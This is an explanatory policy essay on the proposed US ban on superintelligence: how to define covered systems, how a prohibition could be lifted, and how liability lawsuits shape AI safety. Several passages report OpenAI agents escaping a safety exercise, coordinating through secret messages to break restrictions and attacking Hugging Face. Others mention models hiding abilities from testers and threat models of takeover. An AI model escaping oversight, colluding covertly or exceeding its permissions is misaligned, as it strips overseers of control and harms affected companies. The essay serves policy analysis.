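Reason objects that the bill would ban AI for what it could do rather than for any harm it has done. It bases its claim that the bill covers AI already in use on a press release in which the sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". The bill covers models that "greatly" accelerate research, a term lawyers could dispute, but it also covers any model that can "automate" research, with no qualifier.

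The criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, also apply to people who break the rules recklessly. That makes the loose wording a bigger problem, because a criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. Casar still pointed to the bill in November, when he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and an interviewer asked how such a ban would work.

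The sponsors argue that today's models are already out of control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents had found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's office also quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous, and a similar 2023 promise by Anthropic. It accuses all three of racing ahead without taking meaningful steps to keep these promises. Casar told reporters that letting companies set limits based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other ...".

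Some company employees agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

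These incidents are good evidence for putting the strongest current models under outside control, but they don't justify treating those models like superintelligence. The bill also has a separate procedure for advanced AI, which would make little sense if the bill were meant to treat current models that way. Companies would have to pause work on advanced systems until the new department had staff and rules, and could then apply for a charter to build and sell them. If every leading model already shows a forbidden trait, the department would have hardly anything to charter.

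The sponsors' summary suggests one solution, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might be able to train a model not to help with biological weapons while keeping it useful for medicine. That would suit Casar, who hopes AI will produce medical breakthroughs. Removing the first trait on the list would be much harder. Much of AI research consists of writing and testing code, so a model that could no longer help with that research would probably be a poor programmer.

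The bill could instead specify a degree, for example by forbidding a company to use AI that doubles the pace of its own AI research, as estimated by an outside evaluator. METR's work on Anthropic shows that an outsider can at least attempt such an estimate. Anthropic would have been close to the limit, because its models were improving about twice as fast as before and AI was responsible for more than half of the increase, though not necessarily all of it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a doubling is the right limit, but an evaluator could estimate whether a company had reached it.

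### Counting the computing power

Officials can apply a limit on computing power before the system exists, an advantage the other three definitions lack. A company has to reserve thousands of chips for a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take.

The international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would regulate AI development by the number of computing operations used. It would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations and post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour, to 10²³. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and accept monitoring.

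The agreement's limit on private chips is consistent with these numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and developers usually get about 40% of that. Someone with 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities, would therefore need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

The US bill's pause would start at 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft agreement's limit, according to the summary that Stan cites. Two older models show the weakness of a fixed limit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. DeepSeek-R1, released nearly two years later, took about a fifth as many and was much better at mathematics and programming. The US limit would have covered GPT-4 but missed DeepSeek-R1, while the draft agreement's limit would have covered both.

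Any fixed limit on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less of it. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. A system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and the draft agreement would no longer stop anyone from building it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could weaken their agreement, which is one reason it would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

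Hernandez warns that policymakers will use computing power to set the threshold simply because it is the easiest to measure, and that company lawyers will then advise on how to get round it. A developer could, for example, train several smaller models that work together, or use less computing power for training and more for running the finished system. These are good reasons not to rely on computing power alone to identify dangerous systems. They matter less if crossing the threshold only requires a company to submit its model for inspection, which is closer to how laws already in force use such thresholds.

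### One current model under all four definitions

OpenAI released Astra, one of the strongest public models, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and has since updated the model. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

Astra would almost certainly meet the ability definition in the sponsors' first summary, since it at least matches ordinary people across a broad range of tasks. The later wording requires a system to beat human performance in most domains. Astra probably beats the average adult in most domains but probably not the best specialist in each, so whether it meets this definition depends on which humans the court compares it with.

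The 2025 statement's definition almost certainly would not cover Astra. Even Brockman suggested only that it might be AGI, and a system can match people at most kinds of work without outperforming every living person at essentially everything.

The outcome definitions probably do not cover Astra either. No public evidence shows that it could disempower humanity, or that British authorities would be unable to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's agents can break out of a test and damage a company, but overthrowing a government is a much larger task. A prosecutor might have a stronger case under the word "undermining", if the final bill kept it.

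The precursor definition very probably covers it, since a system needs only one of the traits to qualify. The METR estimate that Reason cites is about Anthropic's models, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic at about the same level, and OpenAI's agents have already shown that they can hack and deceive.

OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it used even for GPT-4. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, GPT-4 already exceeded both limits in 2023, and a leading model from late 2026 is very unlikely to have needed less than half as much computing power.

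| Definition | Source | Does it cover Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | US bill, first summary | Almost certainly |
| Ability: beats people in most domains or tasks | US bill as introduced | Depends on which people |
| Ability: outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Statement on Superintelligence | Almost certainly not |
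| Outcome: could destroy or disempower humanity | US bill | Probably not, but hard to prove |
| Outcome: could seriously damage UK security by defeating human authorities | UK bill | Probably not, but hard to prove |
| Precursor: shows any one of six traits | US bill | Very probably |
| Computing power: 10²⁵ operations or more | US bill's pause | Almost certainly |
| Computing power: more than 10²⁴ operations | Draft international agreement | Almost certainly |

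The outcome definitions are closest to what people fear, and they classify Astra most sensibly. But an official could not use them to tell Astra from a successor that could seize power, at least until the successor tried. The precursor and computing definitions are easier to apply, but they cover a product that people already use at work.

That would be acceptable if being covered meant being inspected. A rule could use computing power to decide which developers must come forward, require their models to be tested for precursors, and deny permission to any developer that could not rule out the harms Tegmark wants the law to name. The US bill already has most of these parts. But under the bill a single precursor is enough for a ban, and people who break the ban face prison, even though the precursors are among the bill's most loosely worded provisions.

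## Writing the test that would lift a prohibition

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the Sanders–Casar bill's ban on superintelligence as permanent, so the bill needs no test for lifting it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that can end only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", so a law based on it would have to tell officials how to recognise that consensus. The drafter would have to decide what to ask the experts, who counts as an expert, how many must agree, what evidence they see, what happens if they disagree, and how anyone can challenge the result. Max Tegmark and Dario Amodei have proposed alternatives that don't depend on a consensus, and both proposals have critics.

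### How other drafts end a restriction

According to Sanders and Casar, the bill's separate pause on advanced AI would end once the new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A U.S. Senate bill of March 2026, also by Sanders, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". People would agree on whether Congress had passed a law, but they could argue about whether a weak one safeguarded the public.

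Both conditions are easier to check than a consensus, and neither depends on what scientists think. A board of AI experts would only advise the agency, which could open, publish its rules and end the pause while most researchers still believed nobody could control the next generation of systems.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and development, other developers would hear about it and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Several companies later made similar promises in their own policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records, but each company judges for itself whether it has met the condition for resuming.

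### A draft clause

A clause based on the 2025 statement might read like this:

> Nobody may develop superintelligence unless a panel of 40 qualified experts has examined the developer's safety case, and at least 80% of the panel agree that the chance of people losing control of the system, from the start of training until one year after release, is below 1 in 10,000.

The numbers are only examples, but any version of the clause would need some.

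This clause approves one project at a time, whereas the statement seems to describe a single decision. If one finding lifted the prohibition for everyone, the experts would have to vouch for every company, including the least careful and those not yet founded. An expert judging one developer's plan can look at that developer's security, staff and record.

The panel also needs to know what would count as losing control. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, explains why this is hard to define. An AI would probably take over in many steps, gaining a little more power at each one. Nobody could miss a late marker such as a billion deaths, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. The group prefers early markers, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's own data centre. It admits that these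 are still somewhat vague and may be harder to agree on.

An early marker also makes the limit stricter, because small losses of control are more likely than large ones. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents when they broke out of a safety exercise and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. If an incident like that counts, OpenAI would struggle to show that its risk was below 1 in 10,000.

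The limit applies to each project, so the total risk grows with the number of projects. If the government approved 100 projects exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 1%. Legislators have to decide whether that total risk is acceptable.

Tegmark would exclude anyone with money at stake from the expert panel, which would rule out researchers at the AI companies. A compromise would be to let company researchers give evidence and answer questions without voting. The panel still would not be neutral, because professors who have spent their careers warning about AI or mocking those warnings have reputations to protect.

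### Thirty votes out of forty

Suppose 30 of the panel's 40 members vote that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The clause requires 80%, which is 32 members, so the test fails by two votes.

That result depends on who sat on the panel. Suppose 20 members came from AI companies and 20 from universities, and 18 of the company members agreed but only 12 of the academics did. If the government had instead appointed 30 people from companies and 10 from universities, and each group had split in the same proportions, 27 company members and 6 academics would have agreed, making 33 votes, and the test would have passed. With 10 company members and 30 academics, there would have been only 27 votes. The opinions within each group are the same in all three cases, so whoever appoints the panel can largely decide the outcome.

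The government could avoid this by drawing names at random from a list of qualified people, although somebody would still have to write the list. If 75% of the people on the list agree, a random panel of 40 will produce 32 or more votes about 30% of the time by chance. A developer that could reapply to a new panel after each refusal would have about a two-in-three chance of passing within three attempts. With a panel of 400, this error would happen only about 1% of the time, but developers would probably not want 400 people reading their security plans. A simpler solution would be to send repeat applications back to the same panel unless the developer had changed its plan.

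Abstentions can also change the result. If three of the ten dissenters abstained and the law counted only votes cast, support would be 30 out of 37, or 81%, enough to pass the test.

A vote also discards information, because a member who puts the risk at 1 in 9,000 has the same effect as one who puts it at 90%. A drafter could instead ask each member for a probability and combine the answers. Suppose 39 members say 0.01% and one says 90%, which are roughly the figures that Dean Ball and Tegmark gave in their debate. The median, or middle estimate, is 0.01%. The mean is more than 200 times as high:

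(39 × 0.01% + 90%) ÷ 40 ≈ 2.3%

An estimate of 0.01% is exactly 1 in 10,000, so none of the 39 would count as agreeing if the clause used the word "below". The table is therefore based on a clause in which the drafter has changed "below" to "at most".

| Test | 39 members say 0.01%, one says 90% | 21 members say 0.01%, 19 say 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% put the risk at 0.01% or less | Passes (39 of 40) | Fails (21 of 40) |
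| The median is at most 0.01% | Passes | Passes |
| The mean is at most 0.01% | Fails (2.3%) | Fails (42.8%) |

If the test uses the mean of the panel's estimates, any member who puts the risk above 0.4% can block a project, even if everyone else puts it at zero. With the median, a project could go ahead even if almost half the panel expected disaster.

The mean can be defended if each member is equally likely to be right. There is then a 1 in 40 chance that the correct figure is 90%, and the overall risk is about 2.3%. But that assumption gives a member who has simply made a mistake as much weight as anyone else. No formula can distinguish a crank from the only person who has noticed a flaw in the plan, so the law should make the panel hear a lone dissenter's reasons and answer them in writing before it votes. The 80% vote is probably the best of these tests. Blocking a project takes nine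 dissenters, so one eccentric can't do it alone, and a bare majority can't override serious doubts.

### Deadlock and review

If the panel falls short of the threshold, the prohibition stays in place, so the developer bears the burden of proof. A drafter could reverse that burden by letting a project proceed unless 80% of the panel judged it too dangerous. The same 30–10 split would then allow the project by a wide margin.

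A developer who is refused approval, or a member of the public who objects to an approval, would presumably go to court. A judge can check whether the panel members were qualified and saw the required evidence, and whether officials counted the votes properly, but she is not equipped to estimate the risk herself. Written reasons from both sides of the panel would at least let her check that each side had answered the main objections.

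The law also needs a way to withdraw approval when the evidence changes. The FDA gave manufacturers three years to remove artificial trans fat. That would be far too long for AI, because the length of task that AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year by METR's measure. An approval should probably lapse within months unless the panel renews it, and if a system escapes, an official should be able to suspend the approval the same day.

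### Safety cases

A panel needs evidence to judge a project. The usual way to organise that evidence is a safety case, the developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, a requirement introduced after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

An AI developer might start by claiming that its staff can shut a system down at any time. It would break this into smaller claims: the system cannot copy itself to outside computers, the company's monitors would notice an attempt, and staff could cut the power before it succeeded. Under each claim, the developer would list its evidence, such as the results of outside testers trying to smuggle the model out. It would also state its assumptions, for example that the system does not hide its abilities during tests. A panel member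 who disagrees can then point to the step she thinks fails, which is much more useful to the developer than hearing only that she puts the risk at 3%.

The AI Futures Project thinks a regime based on safety cases would be the best way to control the pace of AI development, if a government could run it well. Outside assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of the estimates to stay below a limit. One very pessimistic assessor could raise the average enough to put a company over the limit, so the choice of weights would matter a great deal.

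The group's example of a limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. If three companies operated at that limit for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. The group calls the 1% figure "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour. It chose 1% by asking what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. As an illustration, it supposes that development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to around 40%.

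If those guesses are even roughly right, no company could honestly claim to meet the draft clause's limit of 1 in 10,000, and the prohibition would be permanent in practice. A legislator who chose an achievable limit would be approving a risk that almost no voter would accept. The 2025 statement avoids this choice by giving no number.

A safety-case regime has an advantage over a simple slowdown, such as a cap on computing power, because it gives companies credit for specific safety measures. A company could reduce its estimated risk by using a safer training method that was ten times less efficient, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to pass its own aims on to its successor. Assessors could also require plans for specific emergencies, such as a training run that produces a more capable system than anyone expected.

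But the regime depends on the assessors, and companies would press them to give low estimates. The AI Futures Project also warns that a malicious government could use the assessors to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that a particular judgment was biased. METR already assesses risks inside AI companies with their consent, but the report that the project cites contains none of the numerical risk estimates this regime needs.

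### Tegmark's "FDA for AI"

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark described an AI regulator modelled on the one for drugs. A company would run the equivalent of a clinical trial, measure how often each harm occurs, and weigh the harms against the benefits. Experts with no financial interest would then decide whether the system was good for the American people overall. The law would name the harms, and the company would work out how to avoid them. Tegmark gave the example of an antibiotic that works well but contains lead. The regulator would not need a rule about lead, because the company would have trouble showing that the drug was safe and would try making it without lead.

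He also expects approval to change what companies spend money on. He put the leading AI companies' spending on safety at about 1%, and said that drug companies spend far more on trials and safety because they cannot sell anything otherwise. Under his system, the first AI company to meet the standard would make a fortune thanks to its safety researchers.

This is quite different from the statement Tegmark was defending. It replaces agreement across a whole field with a decision by a few appointed experts, who could approve a system even if most other scientists objected. Ball said Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime rather than a ban, and in his closing remarks pointed out that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

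Tegmark's panel would also weigh benefits, which the draft clause omits. A patient who takes a risky cancer drug accepts the danger in return for a chance of recovery, but the danger from superintelligence falls on everyone, including people who don't want it. A company could argue that curing most diseases was worth a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a panel told to look for a net benefit might agree.

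### Ball's objections

Ball thinks that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative, and that nobody could prove an AI system will never cause a catastrophe. He would not put his own probability of doom at zero either. Tegmark replied that regulators want a quantity, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure.

Asking for a probability avoids demanding certainty, but the developer still has to support the number. A statistical rule of thumb is that *n* independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer could stage 30,000 attempts by a model to get past its monitors, but it could not measure the risk of takeover by releasing 30,000 superintelligences. Even the staged attempts are good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when nobody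 is testing it. Ball is right that the final number would go beyond the evidence. The law can still require test results for each part of the safety case that can be tested, which is close to what he says aviation regulators do.

It is harder to answer his objection that nobody can study a superintelligence's safety without building much of it, and that a ban would therefore give one approved group a monopoly. In the debate, he connected this to the outcome he fears most, in which a few people control the technology, a protected class lives off its legal privileges, and everyone else has very little power. He thinks licensing would make that outcome more likely.

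The draft clause has a version of this problem, because the panel must judge a system before anyone has trained it. A law could reduce the difficulty by approving work in stages, with each stage producing evidence for the next. Tegmark compared AI with biology, where scientists need special facilities and prior approval to work on dangerous pathogens. Dozens of laboratories worldwide operate at the highest biosafety level, so licences don't have to create a monopoly. But those laboratories aren't competing to sell an extremely valuable product, whereas an approved AI company would have a strong incentive to keep others from getting approval.

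Ball also expects that people would use a general AI regulator to protect jobs. If a beneficial model displaced workers, he thought all nine Supreme Court justices would find that it would not take over the world, while his imagined panel of union representatives and other stakeholders might well block it. He thinks fears about job losses are easy to exaggerate, and said that losing even 5 million jobs over ten years would be slow compared with normal turnover in the American economy.

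A drafter can avoid much of this by asking the panel a single question about loss of control, as the clause above does. US courts can overturn an agency's decision if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, so a company that lost its approval over job losses would have a strong case. But the 2025 statement also requires "strong public buy-in", and voters can withhold their support for any reason, so under that test Ball's problem would remain even if the experts answered only a narrow question.

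Finally, Ball worries that a law would lock in today's assumptions. He would rather let standards develop from experience than have officials invent them. He also thinks groups who sit around thinking about risks tend to overstate them. In his view, anyone who had seen today's AI tools five years earlier would have predicted that they would ruin elections and leave no jobs for software engineers. Tegmark agrees that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars, but says nobody would propose it for hydrogen bombs, because even one mistake would be too many.

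Ball may be right about how people imagine social harms, but experts have made the opposite mistake about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated how quickly AI would manage longer tasks. An expiry date on the clause's numbers would help with both errors by making Congress review them, but it would also give companies a regular opportunity to lobby for a looser limit.

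### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would rely on procedures instead of a consensus. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a US law based on five principles.

Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would stop a much stronger new model from immediately helping to build its successor. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across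 the industry.

The government could block a release, or even internal training, that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting these decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process" so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

Most of this is easier to put into law than the 2025 statement, since an official can check whether a company has done a test or admitted an evaluator. But "unacceptable" is as vague as "safely", and the plan doesn't specify who would define it or how. The plan also appears to reverse the burden of proof. A 30–10 split on the panel would keep the prohibition in place under the draft clause, but under Amodei's plan it would stop a project only if the government decided that the risk was unacceptable.

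Amodei does not want a prohibition. He thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, which is a kind of test, but one that Anthropic would apply to itself.

The waiting period is the most rule-like part. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, which Amodei calls "very substantial"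 in a race where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project suggests waiting much longer, perhaps nine months. If AI's abilities on METR's measure double every 3.6 months, 14 days is about an eighth of a doubling, 60 to 90 days is between half and four fifths of one, and nine months is two and a half doublings. A waiting period also doesn't set a standard that the model must meet, so the law would need to specify what happens if the evaluators are still worried after 90 days.

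On the same day, OpenAI published a rival plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. This process resembles the staged approval that would answer part of Ball's objection. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. That would help an official see when a model had reached a threshold, but a model can predict text well and still be dangerous. The plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

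### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

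Fixed costs do favour large companies. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a $20 billion budget but half of a $40 million one. But a company with $40 million cannot train a frontier model, and Amodei's principles are about frontier models. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest if Congress defines "frontier" badly, or if regulators later extend the rules to smaller developers.

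There might be reasons to cover smaller models too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Exempting them would satisfy Sacks but leave that danger unaddressed, while covering them would create the costs he describes.

A different kind of capture, through evaluators' ties to AI companies, seems more likely. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. The government would depend on their judgment whether it adopted Amodei's plan, an FDA for AI or a panel of 40. Longer bans on moving between evaluation and company jobs would help, but would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Paying evaluators from public funds would also help, but would cost the government more.

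Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the plan from the other direction in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws, but thinks Amodei merely asserts that careful management can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a company could complete every assessment, admit every evaluator and wait the full 90 days, but still build something that nobody can control.

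According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Congress has passed no law since. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

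## What liability law already requires of AI developers

Dean Ball thinks safety standards should grow out of experience. In the debate that Shapira hosted, he described how Americans usually handle a new technology. Companies build it, people use it across the economy, and some of them get hurt and sue. Courts and companies gradually settle on standards that reflect what went wrong, and governments write those standards into law last.

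If he is right, lawsuits, customers, industry norms and narrower rules already push AI developers to meet an implicit safety standard, though no general AI safety law states it. Legislators would then have less need to define "safely", because judges would work out its meaning as they decided injury cases.

Max Tegmark accepts this sequence for most AI, including self-driving vehicles, but not for technologies where even one mistake would be unacceptable. He gave the example of his own laboratory at MIT, where he is not allowed to start plutonium research however careful he promises to be, partly because he could never pay for the damage if someone sued him afterwards.

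Ball and Tegmark both accept that lawsuits can make some products safer, but they disagree about whether lawsuits can do this for the most powerful AI.

### How much care the law expects

Most lawsuits against AI developers include a negligence claim. The person suing has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her injury. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, such as selling a heater after the company's own engineers have warned in writing that it catches fire.

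Ball said companies should be free to release new technology unless they act with "reckless disregard or gross negligence". American law is generally stricter, since ordinary carelessness is enough to make a company pay for an injury. Gross negligence matters mostly when a victim wants punitive damages, which courts add to punish the wrongdoer, or when a customer has signed away the right to sue.

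Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of an AI system causing $10 billion of harm from 1% to 0.2%. The expected saving is:

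(1% − 0.2%) × $10 billion = $80 million

This is more than the safeguard costs, so a company that leaves it out is negligent.

Whether the law requires the safeguard depends heavily on the probabilities. If the safeguard cut the risk by only 0.4 percentage points, it would save an expected $40 million, and the company could reasonably do without it. A harbour master might be able to estimate how often barges break loose, but the AI forecasters who debated existential risk with each other ended up with estimates more than a hundredfold apart. In practice, juries rarely do this calculation, and judges usually ask them instead what a reasonable person would have done.

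A company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Working radios would have let the crews hear the storm warnings, but most tug owners didn't supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer's voluntary safety framework may help show what counts as reasonable care, but a court could still decide that every company's framework is too weak.

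Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. A product may be defective because of a fault in a single copy, an unreasonably dangerous design, or inadequate warnings. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for injuries even if it took every reasonable precaution. Copies of a chatbot are practically identical, so the AI cases are about design and warnings. In many US states, a design is defective if the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost, a test that shares much of the reasoning in *Carroll Towing*.

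### The Character.AI settlement

In the best-known AI case, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months chatting with the app's invented characters. The company argued that strict product liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software rather than a physical good.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. But she limited her ruling to such defects, not "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.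 The app might therefore be defective because it lacks an age check, but not because of a character's opinions. That distinction is hard to draw for a chatbot, since its design determines what it tends to say.

In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit, along with others in Colorado, New York and Texas (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

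Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling established. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says it confirms that courts will judge AI by its function and design instead of exempting it because it is software. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still unsettled whether a chatbot is a product. The law professor Eric Goldman warned soon after the ruling that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

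The settlement also exposes a weakness in Ball's sequence, in which lawsuits produce standards. A settlement produces only a payment and perhaps some private promises. It doesn't bind other companies, and no court has to decide how safe the product should have been.

The threat of paying damages can still lead a company to change its product. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide. Both companies were also under pressure from journalists and regulators, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for these changes.

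### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many more suits. In one, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) uses the complaint to illustrate how lawyers are adapting product liability to AI. In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve such cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

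OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) highlights this phrase because strict liability normally applies to products, not services. The court may also have to decide whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. Another open question is whether Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also covers text that a company's own model writes.

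Even if the families win those arguments, they have to prove that ChatGPT caused the deaths. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, predicts that causation will decide the negligence claims and that the outcome will depend heavily on the facts of each case. In its reply to the Raine family, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. A jury would have to decide how much difference the chatbot made to someone who was already in serious danger.

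Other suits concern people whom a user hurt. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in April 2026. They claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a similar suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

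What a company knew matters in both cases, which could discourage developers from monitoring their users. A developer that monitors closely will find more threats, and victims can then sue it for ignoring them, while one that never looks can say it had no idea. A court could correct this by holding that a reasonable company would have looked, in the spirit of *The T.J. Hooper*.

Plaintiffs continue to file suits over a growing range of harms. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits the same month, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

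Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June. Their main charge is that the company falsely presented its products as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Among other things, they say OpenAI broke a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. A state suing over false claims has an easier task than a family suing over a death, because it mainly has to show that the company promised more safety than it delivered. However, a company can reduce this kind of liability by promising less.

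The states' complaints are also closer than the chatbot cases to the danger that the Statement on Superintelligence is about. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the agents that broke out of a safety exercise and attacked Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Causation could be easier to prove in a case like that, because the company's system does the damage directly rather than through the actions of a troubled user or gunman.

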